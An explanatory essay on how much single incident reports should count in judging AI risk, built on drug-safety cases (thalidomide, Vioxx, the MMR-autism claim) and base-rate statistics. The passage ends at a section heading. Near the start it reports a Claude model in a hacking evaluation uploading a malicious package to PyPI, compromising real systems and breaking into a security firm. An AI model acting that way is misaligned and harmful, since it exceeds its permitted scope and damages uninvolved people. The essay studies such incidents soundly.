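# How Much Single Incident Reports Should Count in Assessing AI Risks

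## What one report can show: occurrence, cause and frequency

A case report is a written account of one person or one event in which a harm followed an exposure. In medicine the exposure is usually a drug, a vaccine or an operation, and doctors, regulators and statisticians have long argued about how much such an account can prove. Much of the evidence on harm from artificial intelligence now takes the same form, with reports of a patient whose delusions grew in conversations with a chatbot, a driverless taxi that crashed, and a software agent that broke into a company's computers. The medical rules for reading single cases apply to these reports too, because the underlying arithmetic doesn't depend on the exposure being a drug.

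One such story comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). During a hacking exercise, one of the AI company's Claude models uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The company had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security firm's infrastructure.

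### Can it, did it, will it

When people read an incident report like this, they ask whether such a thing can happen at all, whether the AI, a person's mistake or coincidence caused the harm in this case, and how often it happens. They usually need that last answer before deciding how worried to be.

*Causality and Evidence* (1994), a review of childhood vaccine safety by a US Institute of Medicine committee, gives these questions short names. "Can It?" is whether the vaccine can cause the illness, at least in some people. "Did It?" is whether it caused the illness in a particular patient. "Will It?" is how often it will cause the illness among people who receive it.

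A confident yes to "Did It?" also answers "Can It?", because anything that has happened can happen. In several instances the committee accepted a causal link based solely on one or more convincing case reports. *Case Reports as Evidence in Pharmacovigilance* (2014), on monitoring medicines for harm, likewise argues that a single anecdote can sometimes prove definitively that a drug caused an event.

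A lack of case reports cannot show that a harm never happens, because the harm may be very rare and because doctors and patients leave many cases unreported. The committee rejected a suspected link only where good controlled studies of adequate size had tested for it and found no evidence of it. It acknowledged that even the largest such studies could miss one extra case per million people.

Case reports alone cannot answer Will It?, the question of how often a vaccine causes an illness. The committee wrote that when the yes to Can It? rests only on case reports, no quantitative estimate of frequency is possible. Such an estimate requires subtracting the rate of illness among similar unvaccinated people from the rate among vaccinated people, and a case report contains neither rate.

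The PyPI upload shows how much the evidence from one report can differ in strength on occurrence, cause and frequency. The log records the commands, so no control group is needed to establish that a model under test can attack a stranger's systems. A reader can also work out most of the cause from the log, but several things had to go wrong together (the open connection, the wording of the task and the model's own reasoning), and Anthropic revised its account of their relative weight within two months. The incident alone gives no indication of how often such attacks happen.

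### Signals, base rates and denominators

Drug-safety specialists call a report that deserves follow-up a signal, meaning that it gives reason to test a causal link but does not prove one. *Defining 'signal' and its subtypes in pharmacovigilance* (Hauben and Aronson, 2009) defines a signal as information from one or more sources that suggests a new and possibly causal association between an intervention and an event, or a new aspect of a known association. The association must be important enough to command the attention of regulators, clinicians or society, likely enough to justify checking, and not already investigated and refuted. A signal is unverified until it is checked, and then becomes verified, refuted, or indeterminate if the evidence does not settle the matter.

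Under this definition, a single report can be enough for a signal. In practice, though, a signal typically comes from more than one report, according to *What is a signal?* by UMC, the Uppsala centre that works with the World Health Organization on drug safety.

The base rate is how often the harm occurs in comparable people or situations without the suspected cause. The denominator is the number of people, doses, miles or runs among which the reported cases arose.

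An incident's estimated frequency depends on which cases are counted in the denominator. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, had ended in a break-in to real systems. Its later search covered some 481 million transcripts of many kinds, and the total then stood at seven runs, or about one in 69 million. Both rates are correct, though the second is nearly 3,000 times lower. Someone who wants to know how models behave in hacking exercises with a possible route to the internet needs the first rate, because the larger group consists mostly of other situations.

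### How many cases chance alone would produce

Most of the harms that people attribute to drugs, vaccines or chatbots also strike people who never used them. If enough people use a product, some will fall ill shortly afterwards for unrelated reasons. The number of such expected coincidences is

E = N × r × w

where N is the number of people exposed, r is the base rate and w is the length of the time window in which an illness would look suspicious. N and w have to match the units of r, so that a yearly rate needs a window in years.

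If coincident cases are rare and arise independently of each other, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for such counts. The US public-health agency CDC models deaths the same way in its mortality statistics. If E is the expected number of cases, the probability of no case is e^(−E), so the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−E).

Suppose a product has 1 million users and the harm strikes 10 people per 100,000 each year regardless of the product. Over a one-week window, the expected number of coincident cases is E = 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 1/52, or about 1.9, and the chance of at least one is 85%. If the harm strikes only 1 person in 10 million each year, E falls to 0.0019 and the chance to about 0.2%.

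Both rates have real counterparts. *Importance of background rates of disease in assessment of vaccine safety* (Black, Eskola and colleagues, 2009) gives base rates collected before mass vaccination against swine flu so health officials would know what to expect. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, occurred at a rate of 10.1 cases per 100,000 a year in Finnish men aged 65 and over. Sudden death within an hour of the first symptoms occurred at a rate of 0.06 per 100,000, or 6 in 10 million, in Italians aged 12 to 35.

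They then used the formula to predict how many cases would occur by coincidence. At a British rate of 0.5 sudden deaths per 100,000 people a year, 10 million vaccinated people would have 5.75 sudden deaths within six weeks of the injection even if the vaccine had no effect. Among 100 million vaccinated Americans, they predicted 200 or more coincident cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome over the same period. The American swine flu campaign of 1976–77 had been associated with an increase in this disorder, so doctors would be watching for it and newspapers would be ready to report what they found.

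In 2006 Israeli officials interrupted the seasonal flu campaign after four people died within 24 hours of vaccination. They did so without calculating how many such deaths to expect by chance. All four people were at high risk because of their age and illnesses, and their deaths looked cardiac. Later analysis put the death rate in such patients above 1 per 1,000 per week, so around 20 deaths within a day of the injection would have been unsurprising. (At exactly that rate, 20 deaths a day corresponds to about 140,000 vaccinated people.) The four deaths drew attention partly because they were clustered in time and place, and one could object that the expected number should be based on the handful of people in that place, not the whole campaign. Black and colleagues answer that random events cluster too. By their account, 55% of California's census tracts will show a statistically raised rate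 of at least one type of cancer by chance, because there are so many types of cancer.

The base rate, r, is the formula's weakest input. Optic neuritis, an inflammation of the eye's nerve, had a base rate of 0.83 per 100,000 a year in Singapore and 17.5 among Swedish women aged 20 to 39. Using the wrong rate would make E wrong by a factor of about twenty.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the European Medicines Agency required vaccine makers to compare observed with expected cases every month. Serradell, Fretta and colleagues (2025) report in *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool* that these comparisons found no new safety concerns, although they did help in examining signals from other sources. Most of these researchers work for the manufacturers, but the difficulties they list are concrete. Many reports lacked a date of onset, and some companies counted those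 cases in every time window. One regulator asked for a search for a rare inflammatory syndrome that also picked up sepsis. The syndrome occurs in 0.5 to 2 children per 100,000 a year after infection, and sepsis in 300 to 600 adults per 100,000, so the comparison was meaningless. Constant news coverage also prompted more reporting, which raises the observed count even when harm has not increased.

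*Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* used past vaccination data to test how often comparisons with historical rates raise false alarms. For outcomes that the vaccines do not cause, most analyses overestimated the risk, and 20% to 100% of the vaccine-outcome pairs produced false signals, depending on the method. The methods seldom missed artificial harms that the researchers had added to the data. Adjusting for age and sex reduced the false alarms but did not eliminate them.

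### How far a report should move belief

Expected coincidences feed directly into Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In odds form it reads:

odds of a causal link after the report = odds before × (probability of such a report if the link exists ÷ probability of such a report if it does not)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. For a bare report, one that conveys only that the harm followed the exposure, the denominator is roughly the chance of a coincident case, 1 − e^(−E). The numerator cannot exceed 1, so a bare report can multiply the odds by at most 1 ÷ (1 − e^(−E)).

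The table applies this ceiling to a reader who initially gives the link a 1% chance, again with 1 million users and a one-week window.

| Base rate per year | Expected coincidences (E) | Chance of at least one | Largest likelihood ratio | Belief in the link afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per 100,000 | 1.9 | 85% | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| 1 per 100,000 | 0.19 | 17% | 5.7 | 5.5% |
| 1 per million | 0.019 | 1.9% | 52 | 35% |
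| 1 per 10 million | 0.0019 | 0.2% | 520 | 84% |

The same kind of report, equally sad and well told, barely changes the belief of the reader in the top row but moves the reader in the bottom row from near-disbelief to a strong suspicion. Even a vivid story is weak evidence if chance would have produced it anyway.

The ratios shrink when the product is more popular. With 100 million users, even the harm in the bottom row has a 17% chance of occurring by coincidence within a week of use. The ratios also shrink when people are watching for many different harms. If reporters and doctors would have written about any of 500 equally rare harms, the chance that at least one of them affects some user in a given week is about 62%, and the ratio for "a strange illness after using the product" is below 2. Calculating E only for the harm that made the news makes the coincidence seem far more remarkable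 than it was.

A good case report gives more than the sequence of events, and each detail has its own likelihood ratio. The details that matter, according to the Institute of Medicine, include the patient's earlier health, other possible causes, the timing, laboratory findings, and what happened when the exposure stopped. Rechallenge, a second exposure to see whether the harm returns, can decide a case, but it is rare with vaccines because few doctors would try it. A full analysis multiplies the ratios together. The Institute's committee found that the numbers for this were often missing or highly subjective, so it informally weighed each detail by how much better it fitted one explanation than the other.

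Details such as timing can make a single report strong evidence of cause. By Black and colleagues' figures, anaphylaxis, a sudden and severe allergic reaction, affected 4.5 per 100,000 Finnish children a year from all causes. At that rate, a million vaccinated children would be expected to have about 0.0025 coincidental cases within half an hour of the injection. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, the plausible window after a vaccine is up to six weeks, and at British rates a million vaccinated people would have about two coincidental cases in that time. The committee drew the same distinction by clinical judgment. If a typical case of anaphylaxis begins minutes after a vaccine, it is "very difficult to blame anything else", but when Guillain-Barré syndrome begins two weeks after a vaccine, the timing doesn't show whether the vaccine caused that patient's illness, because vaccine-related cases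 look just like the others.

This also makes it hard to tell whether a product caused a particular patient's illness, even after it has been proved that the product can cause it. Suppose a product doubles the rate of a common illness. Half of the cases among its users would have occurred without it, and unless the cases differ in their details, no one can tell whether a given patient's case is one of them.

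Doctors do a rough version of this sum in their heads. Vandenbroucke (2001), in *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series*, observes that a clinician surprised by a case is comparing it with an imagined control group, based on the expected course of the disease or the rarity of the combination. Being surprised amounts to estimating that E is small. Vandenbroucke cites a review of 47 anecdotal reports of drug side effects in which further investigation found 35 to be clearly correct. Nobody seems to have repeated that review, and its reports came from doctors who knew what their patients' illnesses normally looked like. The same rate can't be assumed for news stories about a technology whose users nobody has followed.

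### What zero cases and one case say about frequency

A record without harm does not show that the rate of harm is zero, though people tend to read it that way. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, warned surgeons against this, using a rule that the statistician Hanley had published in 1983. Under this "rule of three", if an event has not occurred in n operations, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If the true risk per operation is p, the chance that n independent operations all pass without the event is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n when n is above 30.

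Eypasch applied the rule of three to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, these records were still consistent with rates as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100. Similarly, a thousand AI test runs without a dangerous act are consistent with a rate as high as 3 in 1,000, which would mean 3,000 dangerous acts a day at a million runs a day. This limit assumes that the runs are independent and that the test resembles real use.

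If the event then happens once, the values of the expected number, m, compatible with that observation under the Poisson model range from 0.025 to 5.57, a 220-fold difference. At the lower limit, the chance of seeing at least one event is only 2.5% (1 − e^(−m) = 0.025). At the upper limit, the chance of seeing one event or none is only 2.5% (e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.025). CDC's *Lower and upper 95 percent confidence limit factors* lists the same two limits for a single death.

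One event in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1 in 40,000 to more than 5 in 1,000. The first event in N runs changes the point estimate most, raising it from zero to 1/N, an infinite relative increase. *First time seeing a rare event* (2023) compares the ranges before and after the first event, using a Bayesian method that gives slightly different limits. The 95% interval runs from 0 to about 3/N before the event and from 0.1/N to 4.7/N after it, so it becomes only about 50% wider. Someone who was already using the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at 3/N when no events have occurred, had allowed for most of the rates that the first event makes plausible.

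These intervals assume that someone fixed N before seeing the results, but tests make the news when something goes wrong. If a hundred companies run similar tests and one finds an incident, the public hears only about that company and its N. The rate for the whole group is then lower than the reported case suggests, unless the other ninety-nine had incidents they never found.

### Two opposite errors

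A reader of case reports can dismiss a true warning, usually because the report is only an anecdote and the base rate is unknown. Both objections may be correct even while the drug is harming people. Waiting for more reports can also miss hazards. Vandenbroucke cites a rule of thumb from occupational medicine that a single doctor or agency will notice a new hazard unaided only after seeing at least four cases within a fairly short time, with a risk at least four times the normal one. A product that raises the rate of a common illness by half would probably never stand out in any doctor's practice.

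A reader can also generalise from a coincidence, as Israeli officials did for a time in 2006. In Austria, some people called for the HPV vaccine to be withdrawn after one teenage athlete died. Austria had data on sudden death in adolescents, and the vaccination programme continued.

The Institute of Medicine found that passive reporting systems for drugs and vaccines, which wait for doctors and patients to send in cases, have both false positives and false negatives. Many of the reported cases probably had other causes, and many cases that the drug or vaccine did cause are never reported.

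## Thalidomide and Vioxx: a harm that case reports found and one they missed

Thalidomide, a sedative that the German company Grünenthal launched in 1957, harmed thousands of unborn children, and doctors identified it as the cause by comparing a few dozen cases. Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004, caused heart attacks. The doctors who treated those heart attacks could not have traced them to the drug in the same way, mainly because heart attacks are common among people who don't take it, while the birth defects caused by thalidomide were otherwise rare.

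### Three babies in Sydney and 46 mothers in Germany

On 4 May 1961 the obstetrician William McBride delivered a baby with a blocked bowel and phocomelia of both arms, a defect in which the long bones are short or missing. He had seven years' experience and had never seen a case at his Sydney hospital, which had 4,000 births a year. According to *The History of Thalidomide* (Botting, 2002), a second baby with similar limbs arrived 20 days later and a third on 8 June. McBride found from the case notes that the only drug the three mothers had received was Distaval, the Australian brand of thalidomide. On 13 June he persuaded the hospital to stop using it. He twice asked a professor of pharmacology to test the drug on animals, but the professor thought the evidence too circumstantial to justify the expense.

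McBride's letter to *The Lancet* appeared on 16 December 1961 and was a few sentences long. He wrote that about 1.5% of babies have congenital abnormalities, but that he had seen multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide in pregnancy. He did not say how many babies or mothers this covered. If the three babies were all his cases, a rate near 20% would mean only about 15 exposed women. He ended by asking whether readers had seen the same thing.

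By then the drug was already off the market in Germany and Britain, mainly because of the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz. In a 1992 lecture (excerpted in Whonamedit's *Widukind Lenz*), he recalled that he first suspected thalidomide on 11 November 1961 and had warned Grünenthal by telephone by 16 November. The company withdrew the drug ten days later, largely because of press reports. McCredie's *The thalidomide story* reports that Lenz had by then questioned the mothers of 46 babies with phocomelia, and that 41 of the mothers had taken thalidomide in early pregnancy. In *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities* (1962), a reply to McBride, Lenz wrote that he had seen 52 malformed infants who had been exposed to the drug.

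These figures measure different things. McBride's 20% is the rate of harm among babies of exposed mothers, which a reader can compare with the usual 1.5%. Lenz's 41 out of 46 is the rate of exposure among mothers of affected babies, which means little without knowing how many mothers of healthy babies took the drug. His 52 infants have no denominator, so they give no rate.

Events moved quickly in the last two weeks, but the first affected child had been born on Christmas Day 1956, four and a half years before McBride suspected anything. German doctors missed several chances to find the cause. In 1959 a Munich gynaecologist described a child with phocomelia of the arms and legs and could find no similar case in the German literature, or in the records of the Bavarian institution for disabled children since 1913. He did not learn until 1965 that the mother had taken a flu remedy containing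 thalidomide. Lenz once asked the parent of an affected child about drugs and received a list of ten that did not include thalidomide. In August 1961 the paediatrician Weicker had histories of 20 cases, five of which included thalidomide. He dropped the idea that the drug was the cause because someone had wrongly told him that Americans used it widely and had no such births.

Case reports of a different harm, nerve damage, had helped keep thalidomide off the US market. In the *British Medical Journal* of 31 December 1960, under the title "Is thalidomide to blame?", a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, had described four long-term users with numb or tingling feet and hands. Such reports led Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing the drug for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to ask whether it was safe in pregnancy. She was still withholding approval when the European makers withdrew it.

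### Why so few cases were enough

Phocomelia is extremely rare without thalidomide. *Amelia and phocomelia in Finland* (Pakkasjärvi, Syvänen and colleagues, 2022) cites a worldwide rate of 0.62 per 100,000 births and reports a rate of 0.74 in Finland between 1993 and 2008. At the worldwide rate, a hospital with 4,000 births a year would expect one case in 40 years. In the 36 days from McBride's first case to his third, it would have had about 395 births and 0.0024 expected cases, so the chance of three or more was about 1 in 400 million. McBride's "similar" defects may have included more than strict phocomelia, but even with a base rate ten times higher, the chance would be about 1 in 400,000.

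This rules out coincidence but not some other shared cause, such as an infection. The three babies were weaker evidence that thalidomide was the cause. Even if it was not, there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that all three affected mothers would have taken it if one in ten mothers at the hospital did, and a 1 in 8 chance if half did. McBride had prescribed the drug liberally, according to Vandenbroucke's 2003 commentary for the James Lind Library, *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect*. So his cases showed almost beyond doubt that something new was harming babies, and gave a good but not overwhelming reason to blame this drug.

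German doctors supplied much of the rest of the evidence. The paediatrician Wiedemann had seen four children with such limb defects in the ten years to 1959, then 13 in ten months. He looked for a cause in infection, radiation, contraceptive chemicals and attempted abortion but found none. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, reported that the new type of malformation affected about 1 in 590 newborns in Hamburg (0.17%), while the rates of others had not risen. Better record-keeping would probably have increased the recorded rates of other malformations too.

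The mothers' memories remained a weak point, because a woman whose baby is malformed thinks harder about what she took, and a doctor who suspects one drug asks about it by name. When Weicker rechecked his enlarged collection of cases after hearing of Lenz's suspicion, he found 34 with positive evidence of thalidomide. Edelgard Nowack addressed this problem in a 1965 study, available in English in Newman (2014), *English translations of 3 early German papers*. From 945 records she kept the 82 in which prescriptions, medical records and statements gave a precise date for the drug. The kind of damage depended on when the mother took it. Of 14 mothers of children without external ears, 13 had taken thalidomide between days 34 and 38 after their last period. All ten mothers of children without arms had taken it between days 38 and 43, and the mothers of children with an extra joint in the thumb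 had taken it between days 46 and 50. Faulty memory or an unrelated infection would not produce that order.

Some experts still doubted that thalidomide was the cause. In April 1962 Josef Warkany, then probably the leading authority on causes of birth defects, objected that some mothers who took the drug had normal babies and some mothers of affected babies denied taking it. The mothers with normal babies had taken it after the sensitive days, and some of those who denied taking it had unknowingly done so in mixtures that were not labelled as containing it. Warkany was convinced when the epidemic ended after the drug was withdrawn. McCredie puts the end at eight months after withdrawal, as expected, because an embryo exposed five to seven weeks after the mother's last period is due about eight months later.

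### What a single anecdote can prove

In his 2001 defence of case reports, Vandenbroucke distinguishes discovery from evaluation. The usual ranking of medical evidence, with randomised trials at the top, suits a doctor choosing between treatments, but it does not help anyone notice an effect that nobody has thought of. He argues that case reports have high sensitivity for novelty, meaning they pick up many of the new effects that exist, but may have lower specificity, meaning they also raise false alarms.

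His own example of a false alarm is the supposed link between pregnancy and aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow. Paul Ehrlich first described the disease in 1888, in a young pregnant woman, and for a century doctors listed pregnancy as a possible cause. Vandenbroucke and his colleagues found fewer later case reports than expected, given the enormous number of pregnancies since 1888. Several women had not improved when the pregnancy ended, and had not fallen ill again in later pregnancies.

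Some anecdotes can establish cause without such follow-up. *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* (Aronson and Hauben, 2006) identifies four kinds of finding that can show a drug caused one patient's injury, even when the timing of the injury is uninformative.

| Finding | Example |
|---|---|
| The damage is made of the drug | A kidney stone consisting almost entirely of triamterene, a drug that increases urine output |
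| The place or pattern of the injury fits how the drug works | Tissue damage where a cancer drug has leaked out of a vein, or a mouth ulcer where aspirin touched the lining |
| A physical test reproduces the harm | A skin patch that reacts to the drug under ultraviolet light, with comparison patches for the light and for the inactive base |
| The patient's infection matches the product | The same microbe in the patient and in a live vaccine or a contaminated batch |

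Whether a case counts as definitive depends on its details. A kidney stone that contains only a little triamterene may have begun forming before the patient took the drug, and the drug may then have settled on it. Even for definitive cases, Aronson and Hauben want separate studies to measure the risk.

McBride's cases met none of these conditions. A shortened arm caused by thalidomide looked the same as a rare spontaneous defect, so the evidence against the drug had to come from the number of affected babies.

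### Giving the drug again

Rechallenge can show whether a drug caused a reaction in a single patient because the patient serves as his or her own comparison. Another person might differ in age, genes or habits, but these stay the same in one patient over a few days.

Suppose someone gets a rash on 1 day in 100 for no known reason. The chance of getting one on the day of a first dose by coincidence is 1%, so among thousands of users it will happen to somebody. If the rash clears and returns on the day of a second dose, the chance of a second coincidence is again 1%. The doctor noticed this patient because of the first rash, but could predict the second for a particular person and day, so the drug's many users don't weaken it as evidence.

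A patient who fears a drug may still feel ill just from expecting to. Aronson and Hauben note that a positive rechallenge is stronger evidence when the patient doesn't know which dose contains the drug, or when the doctor also gives a placebo. A patient might go through three drug periods and three placebo periods in random order. If the patient has symptoms in exactly three of the six and the drug isn't causing them, the chance that these are the three drug periods is 1 in 20. With five of each, and symptoms in five of the ten, the chance is 1 in 252.

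Rechallenge requires a harm that comes on quickly, goes away when the drug stops and is mild enough to risk again. Florence's four patients improved when they stopped taking thalidomide, but their symptoms did not vanish, so she might have learned little from a second course, and it might have hurt them further. Rechallenge is impossible for a limb defect or a fatal heart attack. It is often easy with AI systems, because researchers can put a model back into a recorded situation many times without injuring anyone.

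### Why no doctor could see the extra heart attacks

Rofecoxib relieved arthritis and other pain and was meant to be gentler on the stomach than older anti-inflammatory drugs. Many of its users were old, and heart attacks are common in old age. Arthritis itself can also raise the risk (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018, *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*). A doctor whose patient had a heart attack therefore already had explanations other than the drug.

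Results from APPROVe, the trial that led to rofecoxib's withdrawal, can be used to estimate what one doctor would have seen. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes for every 1,000 patients without earlier heart disease. If the drug roughly doubled the combined risk, about 16 in 1,000 would have had one anyway. A family doctor with 50 such patients would then expect 0.8 cases over the length of the trial if none took the drug and 1.6 if all did. Under the Poisson model, 19% of doctors whose patients never took rofecoxib would see two or more cases, and 20% of doctors whose patients all took it would see none. Even a doctor who observed carefully and reported honestly could not reliably detect the added risk from one practice.

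Nor would a closer look at each patient, because a heart attack caused by rofecoxib looks like any other.

### How trials found the risk

The first trial evidence came in 2000 from VIGOR, a Merck trial designed to measure stomach damage. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either 50 mg of rofecoxib a day or 500 mg of naproxen, an older painkiller, twice a day. No group took a placebo. Rofecoxib roughly halved serious stomach and bowel damage. But Patadia and colleagues report heart attacks in 0.5% of the rofecoxib group and 0.1% of the naproxen group.

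The investigators attributed the gap to naproxen, which they thought might protect the heart as aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out. For naproxen alone to explain a fivefold gap, it would have to prevent four in five heart attacks. But the percentages correspond to only about 20 heart attacks against 4, so the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1.7 to 15. At 1.7, naproxen would need to prevent only two in five. The explanation was convenient for Merck and not absurd, but nobody had tested it.

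Unlike VIGOR, APPROVe had a placebo group. It tested whether 25 mg of rofecoxib a day prevented bowel polyps, and *Review of the cardiovascular safety of COXIBs compared to NSAIDS* reports that it found a twofold increase in heart attacks. The increase in heart attacks and strokes appeared after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, more than four years after VIGOR. The label had carried a warning about heart attacks and strokes since April 2002.

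Trials reveal a harm only if their sponsors report it. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on industry ghostwriting, reports that the published results of another Merck trial of Vioxx, called Advantage, left out the deaths of some participants. Jeffrey Lisse, the trial paper's first author, later said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial, and had written the first draft and sent it to him to edit.

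### How many people Vioxx harmed

*Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports a 2005 estimate by Graham and colleagues that rofecoxib may have caused up to 120,000 cardiovascular events in the United States, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal. Any such total is the product of the number of users, their base rate of events, and the extra relative risk from the drug, and the extra risk is the easiest of these to dispute. If users would have had 100 events without the drug, a fivefold risk adds 400 and a twofold risk adds 100.

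Moslemzadeh and colleagues found smaller increases in British family doctors' records, and their two methods gave different results. They first compared 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar users who had not. At the time of the event, 42% of the first group were taking the drug, against 37.5% of the second, which after adjustment meant an 18% higher risk. They then compared the three months before each patient's event with earlier periods for the same patient, and found an 83% higher risk. This second design removes fixed differences between people, but the 83% is probably too high, because rofecoxib use was growing for most of the period and a recent window was more likely to include a prescription whether or not the drug harmed the heart.

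They also suggest that the worldwide toll may have reached 1.3 million events, which is APPROVe's 16 per 1,000 applied to 80 million users. This assumes that every user took the drug daily for as long as the trial participants did. In their own data, the risk was clearly higher only after more than three months of continuous use, and many people take a painkiller for only a few weeks. Graham's estimate and this one both indicate that the harm was very large, but they do not establish its size to within a factor of two.

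### How much goes unreported

Patadia and colleagues used VigiBase, the World Health Organization's collection of suspected drug reactions, to reconstruct what case reports showed at the time. They found no report of a heart attack blamed on rofecoxib until the last quarter of 2003, more than four years after the launch. Reports linking the two first crossed the usual statistical threshold for a signal in the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. The search used three narrow diagnostic terms but left out plain "myocardial infarction", the most common medical name for a heart attack, so earlier reports may exist under that term.

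Reports then rose sharply. Of the 2,422 that the database eventually held, 2,260 (93%) concerned heart attacks that had happened before the withdrawal. The largest increases came in 2006 and 2008, years after the drug had left the market. Drug-safety specialists call this stimulated reporting, a rise in reports caused by publicity or lawsuits rather than by more harm. The 2008 peak mostly reflected heart attacks from years earlier, so it did not measure the danger at that time.

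Health records were better at capturing this harm because doctors record heart attacks whether or not they suspect a drug. In records covering 30 million people in four European countries, Patadia and colleagues found 49 heart attacks among rofecoxib users in 2000, and by the third quarter the users' rate was 4.5 times that of non-users. The estimate later settled at around twice the non-users' rate. It did not correct for the users' poorer health, access to the data would have taken six months to a year, and the researchers already knew which drug and which harm to look for. Even so, the warning was in the health records about four years before it appeared in the case reports.

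Under-reporting is the share of real cases that never reach the people who count them. A 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir put the median at about 94%, and Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate above 90% for serious reactions. Taken literally, the median means about one case in 17 gets reported.

Even so, reports can reveal rare harms. Stricker and Psaty (2004), in *Detection, verification, and quantification of adverse drug reactions*, consider a drug that 600,000 people take, 1% of the British population, and that causes a side effect in 1 user in 10,000, or 60 people. If doctors report 6% of these cases, the regulator should receive three or four reports, and the chance of receiving at least one is 97%. Three or four reports of a harm as rare as phocomelia would be alarming.

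The 94% figure also doesn't justify multiplying the reports for any drug by 17. It is a median across studies of different drugs and settings, and the share of cases reported for one drug can change from year to year, as it did for rofecoxib. Some reports also describe coincidences, so multiplying them would count harms the drug didn't cause. A more serious problem is that doctors report the harms they suspect a drug caused, so the missing cases are concentrated among harms that look like ordinary illness.

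### Which harms reports find

Reports are good for finding harms that are rare without the exposure, visually striking and quick to appear. They tend to miss harms that are common, slow or spread thinly over many people. Stricker and Psaty cite a study in which voluntary reporting, mostly in medical journals, had detected 14 of 18 important drug reactions. That is a high share, but the list couldn't include reactions that nobody had found yet. They also describe hepatitis, one of the most common reasons for withdrawing a drug, as a hard case because so many people get it from other causes. AI incident databases also tend to miss harms that build up slowly across many users.

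A long delay between exposure and harm makes the link harder to spot, but a high base rate of the harm matters more. Doctors gave diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to pregnant women, and some of their daughters developed a rare vaginal cancer about two decades later. One patient's mother suggested the connection, according to Vandenbroucke in the James Lind Library. Researchers then confirmed it by comparing eight patients with 40 other women.

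## The MMR vaccine and autism: how twelve cases misled

William McBride was right about thalidomide after seeing three babies. In February 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a researcher at the Royal Free medical school in London, and 12 colleagues described twelve children whose problems seemed to follow the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. They raised the suspicion that the vaccine could cause autism, a developmental condition that affects communication and behaviour, but they were wrong. Autism is far more common than phocomelia, and parents often begin to notice it at about the age when children get the vaccine.

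### The twelve children

Wakefield, Murch and colleagues (1998), in *Ileal-lymphoid-nodular hyperplasia, non-specific colitis, and pervasive developmental disorder in children*, reported on 11 boys and a girl, aged 3 to 10, at the hospital's bowel unit for children. They wrote that all 12 had developed normally and then lost skills such as speech, which doctors call regression. All had bowel symptoms, and nine had a diagnosis of autism. They thought the bowel disease and the regression were linked.

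In eight of the children, the parents or a doctor had linked the first behavioural symptoms to MMR. The symptoms began an average of 6.3 days after the injection, and never more than 14 days. One boy's history looked like a positive rechallenge. His development had slowed after a measles-only vaccine at 15 months, and his mother described a striking deterioration the day after he received MMR at four and a half.

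The authors acknowledged that they had not proved an association, and that bowel and behaviour problems might have coincided by chance in families who had sought out the clinic. They had comparison groups only for medical tests: 14 healthy children for a urine test, biopsies from five others, and images from the unit's previous seven bowel examinations of children. They had none for the vaccine, so readers could not tell how often autistic children show their first symptoms within two weeks of any given date.

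### Why the timing looked persuasive

Some autistic children would show their first symptoms soon after an MMR injection even if the vaccine did nothing. About 600,000 British toddlers a year received it in the 1990s. If 10 in 10,000 were autistic, about the Danish rate in 2000 (Madsen, Hviid and colleagues, 2002, *A Population-Based Study of Measles, Mumps, and Rubella Vaccination and Autism*), that would be 600 autistic children a year. If their parents' first worries fell evenly over the year around the injection, about 23 of them (600 × 2/52) would show their first symptoms in the two weeks after it. Danish doctors recorded fewer than 2 cases per 10,000 in the 1980s. Even at that rate, there would be four or five such children a year in Britain, and more than 40 between the vaccine's introduction there in 1988 and the 1998 paper on the twelve cases.

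Coincidence alone doesn't explain eight such cases among twelve patients. On the same assumption, an autistic child has a 1 in 26 chance of showing the first symptoms in those two weeks. In an ordinary sample of twelve autistic children, the chance of eight or more doing so is about 1 in 500 million. Either the vaccine had some effect, or the twelve were not an ordinary sample. The paper described them as "consecutively referred", which suggests that the unit had taken suitable patients as they came, and a reader who believed this had good reason to worry.

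### How the children reached the clinic

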